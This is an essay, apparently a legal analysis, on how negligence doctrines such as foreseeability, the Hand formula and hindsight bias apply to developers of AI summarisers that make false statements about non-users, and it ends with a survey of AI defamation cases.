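Judging foreseeability also requires looking at the evidence. The owners of ships damaged in the same harbour fire later brought their own claim and won, by persuading the Privy Council that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire.

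The exact way the harm comes about matters less. In November 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside. The younger one knocked it into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and he fell in and was terribly burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), all five judges in the House of Lords ruled for him. The workers could have foreseen that a child would burn himself with a lamp, and it made no difference whether the paraffin burned or exploded. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably.

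Nine months later, the England and Wales Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Someone at a factory accidentally knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men went closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. His lawyer argued that the eruption was just a bigger version of a splash, which everyone knew could burn.

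Lord Justice Diplock replied that the cover presented two separate risks. One was a splash, which could burn people within about a foot of the bath. The other was the eruption, which came from a chemical change in the cover and threw liquid over a wide area. People in the trade had used such covers for more than 20 years without knowing that this could happen.

So the lamp was a known danger that caused harm in an odd way, while the cover was a danger that no one had recognised. A model that misreads a joke about a real person is much more like the lamp. The defence in Doughty's case would also work only once, because experiments after the accident showed that the covers erupted whenever they sank into liquid hotter than 500 degrees. The next factory to use one could not claim ignorance. Reports of AI errors weaken that claim too, so a developer that releases a feature like X's now has less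 excuse for turning jokes into news than X may have had in April 2024.

### People who never bought the product

Manufacturers could once defend themselves against many of the people their products injured by showing that those people had bought nothing from them. Cardozo abandoned this rule in the New York Court of Appeals' *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), twelve years before Palsgraf's case. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), a history of the rule in New York's courts, calls his abandonment of it "startling".

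Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wheel made of defective wood crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer, its customer. Judge Cardozo pointed out that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. He held that a manufacturer must take care if its product would endanger life and limb when badly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without further testing.

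Cardozo required a danger that was "not merely possible, but probable", by which he meant that a defective wheel would probably injure someone. The defect itself could be rare. According to the dissenting judge, the supplier had sold Buick 80,000 wheels, and this was the first found to be made of defective wood. For a developer, the corresponding question is what will probably happen to someone if an alert falsely accuses them of murder. Readers of summaries resemble the car's users because they rely on the product without testing it again.

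Unlike MacPherson, Anna Waters was not using the product that injured her. In April 1962 a nearly new Rambler station wagon crossed onto the wrong side of a California road and hit her car, apparently because the wagon's drive shaft had come loose. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the manufacturer and the dealer under strict liability, which makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was not careless. The judges thought that bystanders should, if anything, have more protection than buyers, because a buyer can inspect the car and choose a reputable manufacturer, but a bystander can do neither.

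This reasoning, which does not depend on strict liability, fits non-users of AI products well. An iPhone owner who distrusts the summaries can turn them off, but the people described in the messages can't, and they have no say in which model the phone runs.

In Weirum's case, the danger came from how an audience reacted to a broadcast. In July 1970 the Los Angeles radio station KHJ, which had nearly half the city's teenage listeners, sent a disc jockey around in a conspicuous red car and announced where he was going. The first listener to find him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won a cash prize. Two teenagers who had missed one prize followed him toward the next, racing each other at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car off the road and killed its driver, who had nothing to do with the contest. A jury awarded his family $300,000, and the California Supreme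 Court upheld the award.

KHJ objected that no one had been hurt before. The court replied that this objection confused foreseeability with hindsight, and would mean that the first victim could never recover. The disc jockey had noticed cars following him from stop to stop, which was enough warning. KHJ also argued that it was entitled to assume other people would drive carefully. But the contest encouraged them not to, and their recklessness was the danger that made the contest negligent. The court distinguished the contest from an ordinary sale, where customers might hurry because stock is limited but the shop has not set them racing on public roads.

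A developer could make the same two arguments about a new summary feature, but they would be equally weak. The developer cannot rely on readers to check the original when the feature exists to save them from reading it. A plain search box that returns links is closer to the ordinary sale.

### Section 29: matching the harm to the risk

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US tort law, is not binding, but courts may adopt its rules. Section 29, which Garmisa (2021) quotes, limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In a standard example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because someone might get shot, whereas any heavy object could have broken her toe, so the hunter is not liable for that injury.

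The harms that section 29 covers depend on what would make releasing an AI summariser careless. If the reason is that it makes false claims about people, the section covers a colleague who loses a promotion because of one. It would not cover a driver who crashes because the phone buzzed, since an accurate alert would have made it buzz too.

Harm can fall within the risk even if a third person deliberately inflicts it. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) describes how a lower court applied this approach to a man who had gone to help a taxi driver. The lower court reasoned that another person's crime does not necessarily end the defendant's responsibility if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected. Strangers who threaten someone because of a false report that he is a sex offender choose to do so, but their reaction is a large part of what makes the report dangerous.

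The *Restatement* also holds that foreseeability should not decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Duty is a question of law for the judge, while foreseeability depends on the facts of the case, which are normally for the jury. Under section 7, courts presume a duty when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm (Stapleton, 2009). The jury then considers foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was among the risks. Iowa's highest court adopted this approach in 2009, in a case about a trampoline that a storm had blown onto a road, and told lower courts to stop considering foreseeability when deciding on duty (Sloven, 2015). Reynolds and Scales (2010), in *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, advised lawyers who defend companies to learn the new rules, which leave judges less room to dismiss a claim early.

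Other courts have not gone as far as California, which treated foreseeability as a primary consideration for duty in Weirum's case. In Quiroz v. ALCOA (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court excluded foreseeability from the duty question but declined to presume that anyone who creates a risk owes a duty. The family of a man who had been exposed as a child to asbestos on his father's work clothes therefore lost. Under this approach, a non-user may have no claim even if the harm to him was foreseeable.

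A developer planning a release has to work out which harms its feature makes more likely, regardless of the stage at which a court would consider foreseeability.

### How broadly should a developer describe the error?

Almost any accident can be called foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how specifically it is described. In 2024, Grok falsely reported that the basketball player Klay Thompson had vandalised houses with bricks. If the error was turning slang about bricks into a crime report, it was hard to foresee, because nobody testing Grok was likely to have tried that phrase. But it was easy to foresee that a model might take figurative speech about a named person literally, since sports fans constantly write that players shoot, steal and kill. In 2018, computer scientists had even run a public competition on detecting irony in tweets.

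The American legal scholar Clarence Morris made this criticism of the foreseeability test in the early 1950s. One of his examples was a Texas case in which a railway had let a crossing become muddy. A man was helping to pull a car out when his wooden leg stuck in the mud and the tow rope caught and broke his good leg. The railway could hardly have foreseen that accident, but it could have foreseen that travellers would get hurt trying to free themselves from the mud. The court preferred the simpler description and found for him. Morris thought that many accidents were plainly typical or plainly freakish, but that in the cases between, a lawyer could win by persuading the court either to consider the odd details or to ignore them.

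The two British cases about burns seem to bear him out. Lord Pearce, who sat in both, called the exploding lamp "but a variant of the foreseeable", then nine months later thought it "quite unrealistic" to describe the erupting cyanide as a variant of splashing. Both conclusions are defensible, but the word "variant" doesn't explain the difference. Stapleton similarly questions how transparent and consistent the *Restatement*'s language of risk is. The commentary to section 29 contains no rule for choosing how general the description should be.

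The test's defenders do not claim it is precise. Owen (2009) emphasises its long connection with fault, and quotes a judge's 1850 opinion that no one should be liable for consequences "which no reasonable man would expect to follow". If a person could not have foreseen a harm, it is hard to say they did wrong by not preventing it. Zipursky (2009) disagrees with parts of the *Restatement* but defends its scope-of-the-risk standard, and argues that the standard makes most sense if negligence is a wrong done by one person to another, much as Cardozo thought. A test that ignored foresight would still need some limit on liability, and the older rule about "direct" consequences was no easier to apply.

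Courts choose a description after the accident, when one side already wants a particular answer. A developer has to choose before release, which makes the problem easier, because it needs a description only in order to decide what to do. The following rule should work in most cases: **describe the error as broadly as possible while still identifying who could be hurt, how, and what the developer could test or change.**

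| Description of the Thompson error | What could the developer have done with it? |
|---|---|
| The model makes mistakes | Very little, as it suggests no particular test |
| The model takes figurative speech about a named person literally, and accuses them of something | Test it on jokes, slang and sarcasm about real people, and hold back accusations that rest on them |
| The model takes basketball slang as a report of a crime | Run a narrower test that would miss other sports and other jokes |
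| The model turns a joke about bricks into a vandalism story | Block one phrase, if anyone had thought of it |

The second description is the right one. X warned in small print that Grok was an early feature, which shows that the company foresaw errors at the first level, but that level was too general to protect anybody.

The rule gives sensible answers in the older cases too. Closing the manhole or leaving someone to watch it would have protected the boy whether the lamp burned or exploded, so the description can leave out the explosion. The precautions against splashing were to keep people a short distance from the cyanide bath or to handle the covers gently, and neither would have prevented the eruption. Not knocking the cover in at all would have prevented both, but the factory lowered metal parts into the bath all day and had no reason to think that a cover sinking quietly was any worse.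 The requirement to say how people could be hurt deals with the Sydney fire, because "damage from spilled oil" would cover both the dirty slipways and the burning wharf without distinguishing them.

A developer could still choose a description that makes its own omission look reasonable. This is harder if the developer writes its descriptions down before release and updates them when someone reports a new error.

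Some legal scholars doubt that foreseeability works for AI at all. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, discusses a cancer program that found useful signs in the tissue around tumours, where pathologists had not expected them. Systems that learn can surprise their designers, and if courts treat the surprises as unforeseeable, victims may have nobody to sue. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, focuses mainly on people who rely on AI, such as doctors and drivers, and lists the difficulty of predicting its errors among the problems for negligence law.

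Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply less to the developer of a summariser. A doctor who uses an AI tool sees one output at a time and may be unable to tell whether it is wrong. The developer can run the model a million times and learn that it invents associations when a text is ambiguous, as AI Forensics found with Apple's model, and roughly how often. The developer still can't predict which summary will defame whom, but an unpredictable output from a known weakness is like the exploding lamp. Scherer's argument would be much stronger for a kind of error that no test or published incident had suggested, at least the first time it happened.

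### Injured bodies and injured reputations

Nearly all of these cases involve burns, crashes or damaged property. Most false summaries cause no physical harm, and it is much harder to recover damages in negligence for the loss of only money or reputation.

The American Law Institute's separate volume on economic harm recognises no general duty to avoid causing financial loss by accident. English law also limits liability for such loss. In 1990 the House of Lords held that accountants who had carelessly overstated a company's profits owed no duty to a bidder who relied on the figures to take it over. The judges required more than foreseeability, including a close enough relationship between the two sides. Otherwise one careless statement could make its author liable to an unlimited number of people for unlimited sums.

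Defamation law, which has its own rules about falsehood and fault, usually governs claims about reputation. Courts are reluctant to let people avoid those rules, and the protection they give to free speech, by suing for negligence instead. In Weirum's case, KHJ invoked the First Amendment, but the California Supreme Court held that it does not permit physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". Because that reasoning was about physical injury, it would not have helped the family if the broadcast had only insulted their father.

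So the obstacle is the kind of harm, not the fact that words caused it. In a nineteenth-century case that Cardozo relied on in *MacPherson*, a seller had mislabeled a jar of poison. A medical summary that leaves out a patient's allergy is a close modern equivalent. The patient did not request the summary and may never see it, but could have an ordinary negligence claim if the wrong drug causes an injury. Developers of hospital tools should therefore treat these cases as fairly direct guidance on their legal position, but developers of news alerts should not.

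Courts sometimes recognise a duty of care even for harm to reputation and income. In Spring v Guardian Assurance (1994), the House of Lords held that a company owed a duty of care to a former worker when it wrote a reference about him for a prospective employer. Like a non-user described in an AI summary, he was the subject of a text written for someone else. But the judges relied on the company's relationship with him, which was employment or something close to it, whereas an AI developer has usually never heard of the person its product describes.

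These limits concern who should pay and how far liability should extend, and they don't make the harm harder to foresee. The bidder in the 1990 case could lose even if the accountants should have expected someone to rely on their figures. A developer that wants to prevent harm can therefore use the reasoning in the physical injury cases without assuming that a court would award damages.

Suppose a developer is planning a feature that condenses a school's group chat for parents into a daily digest. Parents pass on rumours, and a summary may turn "someone said Mr Lee was shouting at the children" into a statement that he was, which is a recognisable type of error. The people at risk are the teachers, pupils and parents named in the chat, some of whom will not receive the digest, and the likely harm is to their work and standing at the school. The developer can't know which teacher or rumour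 will be involved, but it can collect a few thousand messages that repeat hearsay about named people, run them through the model, and count how often a rumour comes out as a fact.

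## Reasonable care: how much precaution a foreseeable harm calls for

Suppose the developer finds that the school digest presents one rumour in 200 as fact. The developer can now foresee the harm but still has to decide whether to act. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, meaning the precautions a careful person would take, given how likely and serious the harm is and how hard it would be to prevent.

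### A cricket ball and an oil spill

On 9 August 1947 Bessie Stone was standing outside her house in Manchester when a ball from the neighbouring cricket ground hit her. It had travelled nearly 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. Two men who had belonged to the club for over 30 years agreed that the hit was quite exceptional for that ground. About six balls had reached the road in roughly three decades, and Stone argued that even one would have been enough warning.

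Miss Stone, who was hit by a cricket ball, lost in the House of Lords in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). The club knew that a ball could leave the ground and hit someone. But Lord Porter said that if a conceivable possibility of injury were enough for liability, no one could safely drive a car or fly an aeroplane. English courts still follow the decision. Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the High Court reaffirmed it in November 2020, after a lower court had tried to distinguish it. The lower court had thought a warning necessary, according to the grounds of appeal published by The National Archives.

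Lord Reid, who had sat in Stone's case, later delivered the Privy Council's judgment in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, the second claim over the Sydney Harbour fire. The risk of fire was small too, but he held that a careful person would leave a small risk alone only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, because letting the oil escape was an offence and wasted valuable fuel, and he only had to stop it. The owners of the damaged ships won £81,000.

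The developer of the phone summariser in the worked example could not rely on Stone's case. Lord Reid thought a mathematician would have expected an injury like hers only once in thousands of years, whereas the summariser generates 4,000 false and adverse statements a day.

The cost of prevention also differs between cricket grounds and software. A body that ran 5,000 cricket grounds, each with one injury every 5,000 years, would expect one injury a year, but it would also have to pay for 5,000 higher fences. A developer can write a filter once and install it on every phone, so only the inconvenience to users grows as more people use the product.

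### The barge without an attendant

The best-known formula for this comparison comes from an accident in New York Harbor. On 4 January 1944, six barges broke loose after men from a tug adjusted their mooring ropes. One of them, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller punctured the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

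In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He noted that a storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in those conditions, and he left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

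The comparison has to be made for one precaution at a time, because the benefit of a precaution is the loss it would prevent, which is often less than the whole loss. An attendant would not have stopped the barges breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest, but he would have noticed the leak and called for help. So the owner recovered the full cost of the collision but only two-thirds of the cost of the sinking.

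### Pricing a filter for the phone summariser

Suppose one in 1,000 of the 4,000 daily statements causes somebody a loss of $10,000, perhaps because an employer believes it. That makes four losses a day, totaling $40,000. Suppose also that a filter showed the original alert instead of a summary for stories about crime, death and sexuality. If it prevented 90% of the loss, it would save $36,000 a day.

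The developer has to weigh this against what users lose. If reading the original takes five seconds longer, and users' time is worth $20 an hour, each missing summary costs about 3 cents. A broad filter that held back 1% of all summaries, or 2 million a day, would cost $60,000 a day, which is more than it saves. A narrower filter could hold back a summary only when the story also names someone. If that applied to 400,000 summaries a day, the cost would fall to $12,000 with nearly the same protection.

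The table compares these filters with two other precautions. One is a second model that checks summaries against their sources and catches half of the remaining harmful errors. All the figures are assumptions.

| Precaution | Cost a day | Loss prevented a day |
|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| Narrow filter | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| Checking model alone | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Narrow filter and checking model | $22,000 | $38,000 |
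| Withdrawing the feature | $1,000,000 | $40,000 |

Under Hand's formula, the developer owes the narrow filter but not the checking model, even though the two together cost less than the loss they prevent. Once the filter is in place, only $4,000 of daily loss remains. The checking model would prevent half of that, $2,000, at a cost of $10,000.

Looking at totals can also mislead in the other direction. A developer could conclude that it had been careful enough by showing that withdrawing the feature would do far more harm to users than it would prevent, without explaining why it had not added the narrow filter.

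The filter would also take some engineering. If that cost $500,000, the filter would pay for itself in about three weeks. But if the rate of false and adverse claims were a tenth of the assumed rate, the narrow filter would save only $3,600 a day and would not be worth its cost. A developer should therefore measure that rate before refining the other figures.

### Losses that are hard to price and fall on other people

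An obvious objection is that nobody knows what a reputation is worth. The $10,000 figure is invented, and the example leaves out any distress or quarrels caused by the 3,996 daily statements that don't lead to someone losing a job.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by calculating a break-even figure, which is how bad a loss must be to justify the precaution. The narrow filter costs $12,000 a day and prevents 3.6 serious losses, so it is worthwhile if preventing each loss is worth more than about $3,300. Judging whether losing a job over a false accusation is worse than losing $3,300 is much easier than putting an exact value on the harm. This method fails when the value of the harm is close to the break-even figure, or when the harm is so varied that no single value represents it.

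A second objection is that the harm falls on someone who gets none of the benefit. Users get the convenience and the developer gets the sales, but somebody else loses a job. Adding these gains and losses together treats saving millions of users five seconds each as compensation for that person's loss.

Defenders of the formula reply that it at least makes the developer count the outsider's loss, which user satisfaction scores leave out. Many people who are non-users on one occasion use the same feature on another, so over time they may gain more than they lose. But people with old phones gain nothing, and a suspect in a police report is far more exposed than the officer who saves time by using the software. The threat of damages also has little effect on a developer if the people harmed never find out, or if the law gives them no claim.

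Non-users also never agreed to the risk, and had no chance to refuse it or ask for something in return. That is a good reason to resolve doubt in their favour when the estimates are uncertain. But consent can't be required in every case. Bessie Stone hadn't agreed to the risk from the cricket either, and a rule that required everyone's consent would prohibit most traffic and most journalism.

Some lawyers and philosophers go further and think that fairness to the people exposed should decide the matter, instead of the total cost. Lord Reid took a view like this in Stone's case, where he thought the difficulty of preventing a substantial risk was irrelevant. If a club could not play cricket on a ground without creating such a risk, he thought, it should not play there at all. He later counted cost in the oil case, but as a reason for leaving a small risk alone. The American legal scholar George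 Fletcher argued in 1972 that people should be able to recover for harm from risks greater than those they impose in return. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but the man whose arrest a model summarises poses no comparable risk to the phone's owner.

The two approaches would lead to different conclusions about the summariser if the developer could not build the narrow filter, perhaps because its name detector missed people identified only by their job. The broad filter costs $24,000 a day more than it saves, so it fails Hand's test. On the fairness view, the developer should still install it. Each user would lose only five seconds about once every five days, which no user could reasonably complain about, while three or four people a day would avoid losing $10,000 each.

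If small benefits to many people could never outweigh a serious loss to one, as that view holds, it would be hard to justify letting people drive for pleasure. The view is more convincing as a minimum standard, under which a developer should take any precaution that users would barely notice, even if the total inconvenience exceeds the expected loss. For more burdensome precautions, some comparison of the total burden with the expected loss seems unavoidable.

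### Is it enough to do what other developers do?

Developers often defend their precautions by pointing out that competitors take no more. Hand considered this defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two barges off New Jersey. Weather forecasts went out by radio twice a day. Four other tows had sheltered in Delaware Bay, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The two tugs missed both forecasts because their owner had not supplied radios and the masters' own sets were not working.

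Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that it is never the final measure, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it let the crew receive warnings they could get no other way. He held the tugs liable, adding that there was no settled custom in any case and that he thought the companies that had found radios necessary were right.

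Industry custom deserves more weight when many independent firms have arrived at the same practice after years of accidents, especially if their customers bear the losses and can demand better. But AI summaries are only a few years old, a few large companies set the practice, and the people harmed are not their customers. If three out of four developers skip a test, they may be rushing to keep up with each other. Such comparisons can still affect the result in court. A Georgia judge cited OpenAI's industry-leading efforts among the reasons for finding that it had taken reasonable care.

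If one developer takes a precaution, that is better evidence of what reasonable care requires than several others' failure to take it, because it shows that the precaution is practical. After Apple suspended its summaries for news and entertainment apps alone, for example, a competitor could hardly claim that filtering by type of app was impossible. But other developers did not necessarily owe the same precaution, since Apple acted after weeks of bad publicity and a small firm may not be able to afford everything Apple can.

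### Why a risk looks obvious afterwards

Courts judge precautions after someone has been hurt, and knowing about the injury changes how likely it seems to have been. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read that one of the outcomes had really happened, which was false for most of these groups.

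In all 24 of the experiment's comparisons, which covered several events, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In one version, the estimate for a British victory rose from 34% to 57%. Students who believed the British had won also gave more importance to a remark that British officers had learned caution from their defeats.

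In the second experiment, students had to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but the difference was still 9.2 points. In the third, they guessed what other students without that knowledge would have answered, and the difference was 8.7 points.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect on Hand's formula. They asked 76 Stanford undergraduates whether a city should pay $100,000 a year for someone to operate a drawbridge in winter. The operator could prevent a flood that would cause $1 million of damage, so the expense was justified if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

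Twenty-five of the students acted as a planning committee before any flood. The other 51 acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery, and heard almost identical evidence from the same actors. Only 24% of the planners would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors found the city liable for not hiring one. For about half of the jurors, the recording included a judge's warning about hindsight and an instruction to imagine other ways things could have turned out. These additions made almost no difference, as 56% of the jurors who heard them found the city liable, compared with 58% of the others.

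The students decided alone, without the discussion a real jury would have, and the researchers left out the usual instruction that the person suing must prove the case. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* separates hindsight bias from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless. The drawbridge results could reflect both biases, although the jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

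Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, which describes a 2022 experiment, also found the bias. But when participants who knew the outcome then had to judge it as if they didn't, their average estimate fell from 59% to 49%. So the effect is probably real, but people's ability to correct for it may depend on how the question is asked.

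### Writing the estimate down before release

A developer can't rely on anyone's memory, including its own, of what seemed likely before an incident. Fischhoff also describes a study of people who had predicted how President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union would turn out. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A dated record made before release would preserve the original estimate. For the summariser, the record should include the error rate and how the developer measured it, the likely harm to non-users, each precaution considered, its expected cost and benefit, and the reason for any rejection.

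Such a record can also be used against the developer. A note saying that the developer rejected a $12,000 filter would look terrible next to a photograph of someone who had lost a job, and some lawyers would prefer that nobody wrote it. But the developer should reject the filter only if the figures support doing so, and in that case the note is the best available evidence that the decision was reasonable at the time.

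The estimates may be too low. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of an opposite bias, in which people underestimate how likely an event is before it happens. A team about to launch a product has an additional motive to underestimate the risk. Measured error rates and a reviewer from outside the team are therefore more useful than a confident guess.

An incident can also be evidence of how large the risk was beforehand. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for not considering this systematically. Suppose a developer expected one serious incident every ten years and had one in the first week. The chance of that was about 1 in 500 if the estimate was right, but about 1 in 5 if the true rate was one a month. The developer should now assume that its estimate was badly wrong and reconsider the precautions it rejected, even if the original decision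 was reasonable on the evidence it had.

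## Court rulings on false AI statements about real people

An incident gives a developer new evidence about how often its model errs, and a complaint can also alert it to a particular falsehood. Courts hearing defamation claims against AI companies have begun to decide how much each kind of knowledge matters, but they have had few chances. In Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh counted only nine such claims in US courts as of June 2026. The two newest alleged that an AI had mischaracterised real material rather than invented something.

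### What the person described has to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. The person suing must show that the statement was about them and that it reached at least one other person, which lawyers call publication. States differ on the details. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) explains that a claimant in Delaware must also show that the recipient would understand the statement as defamatory and that it caused an injury, although courts presume the injury for certain kinds of accusation. A phone alert read by one person can therefore be defamatory, but the person it describes may be unable to prove that anyone saw it.

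The claimant must also prove that the publisher was at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who the claimant is. In most states, a private person has to prove only negligence, meaning that the publisher was careless about whether the statement was true. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The publisher need not have acted out of spite. The US Supreme Court introduced this rule for public officials in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), to leave room for honest mistakes in public debate, and soon extended it to other public figures. Someone who is prominent only in a particular controversy is a limited-purpose public figure and has to meet the same standard for statements about that controversy.

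Actual malice is hard to prove against any publisher because the evidence must be clear and convincing. If the publisher is a company, the claimant has to show what the people responsible for the publication knew. This requirement works for a newspaper, where a reporter and an editor read the story before it appears. Nobody at an AI company reads a summary before the user does, so its staff can hardly doubt a particular sentence until someone complains about it. Negligence does not require knowledge of the sentence. A court can instead consider whether the company took reasonable care when it built and released the product.

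The best-known disputes have reached different stages, and only one of the US courts has examined any evidence.

| Dispute | What the AI falsely stated, according to the claimant | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia, May 2025 | A radio host faced an accusation of embezzlement | Judgment on the evidence, without a trial | OpenAI won |
| Frankfurt Regional Court, September 2025 | Incorrect information about a medical procedure | Request for an injunction | Google won |
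| Wolf River Electric v. Google, January 2026 | A state had sued a solar company | Dispute over which court should hear the case | Returned to a Minnesota court |
| Munich Regional Court, May 2026 | A publisher ran subscription scams | Preliminary injunction | The publisher mostly won |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware, July 2026 | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Motion to dismiss | The case continues |
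| Keene v. Google, Illinois, September 2026 | A former FBI informant was serving a life sentence for murder | Motion to dismiss | The case continues in part |

### Walters and the reader who did not believe the summary

Walters v. OpenAI began with a minor task, when a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation. After Riehl's repeated attempts, ChatGPT generated the claim that the lawsuit accused the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement, and it identified the treasurer as Mark Walters, a nationally known radio host, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had seen ChatGPT make things up before. Within about an hour and a half, he knew the accusation was false.

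The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. First, the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because he had received several warnings about errors and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. Second, Walters had not shown fault. Third, he had suffered no damage, as he admitted. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasoning at length.

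The ruling on fault is the most relevant to foreseeing harm. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent things. The court replied that no case had held a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Walters's rule would make a developer strictly liable for every error its language model made, however careful the developer was.

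The ruling does not rule out every claim by someone harmed by a foreseeable error. Walters presented no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had failed to do it. He objected to the release of the whole product and did not identify a precaution that OpenAI should have added. Someone who could show that a cheap filter would have blocked accusations of crime against named people would be making a different argument, which the court did not reject.

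The court also found no actual malice. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company had worked extensively to reduce invented statements and that its efforts were industry-leading. Walters did not rebut this. According to Eric Goldman's blog, a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers may struggle to.

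The Walters ruling is weak guidance for other disputes because it comes from one state trial court and concerns one sceptical reader and a claimant who did not challenge the main evidence. If ChatGPT had given the same summary to an employer who was considering hiring Walters and had never seen a model invent anything, the ruling's first and third grounds might both have failed.

### Two claims that survived an early challenge

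Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, alleges that in December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received further complaints from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

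Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs from the following two months. They include claims that he had raped a minor, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of these claims is true.

In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge has to assume the claimant's allegations are true. Delaware's test is also especially lenient, because a claim survives if the claimant could conceivably win, whereas federal courts require the claim to be plausible. Google had also accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not have to decide that question.

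The leniency shows in how Adams treated the AI's statements about itself. According to Starbuck, Google's AI generated admissions that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that its engineers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google objected that Starbuck could not treat the AI as unreliable about his life but reliable about itself. The judge would not rule out that both admissions were true. When Starbuck sued, Volokh had called such admissions red herrings on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), because what an AI generates about the facts is not evidence of them. He is surely right, since a chatbot can invent an answer about its own records or motives just as it can invent a criminal conviction. This part of the case will therefore probably shrink once the two sides exchange evidence.

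The second claimant, Jimmy Keene, went to prison in the 1990s for conspiring to distribute drugs. The FBI recruited him there to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and a television series later told the story. In May and June 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" saw Google AI Overviews stating that he was serving life without parole. One added that he had murdered three women. The overviews cited Wikipedia, but the linked page contained neither claim. The model may have attributed parts of Hall's story to Keene.

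Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let Keene sue over three of the four statements, but not the fourth, that he had a conviction for drug trafficking. Keene had pleaded guilty to the drug conspiracy in 1997, although the authorities later expunged the conviction. The judge decided only that Keene had alleged enough to continue. As in Starbuck's case, he did not decide whether Google was at fault.

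### Whose statement is an AI summary?

A developer can argue that it merely passed on other people's information. Google made this argument in Munich, and lost.

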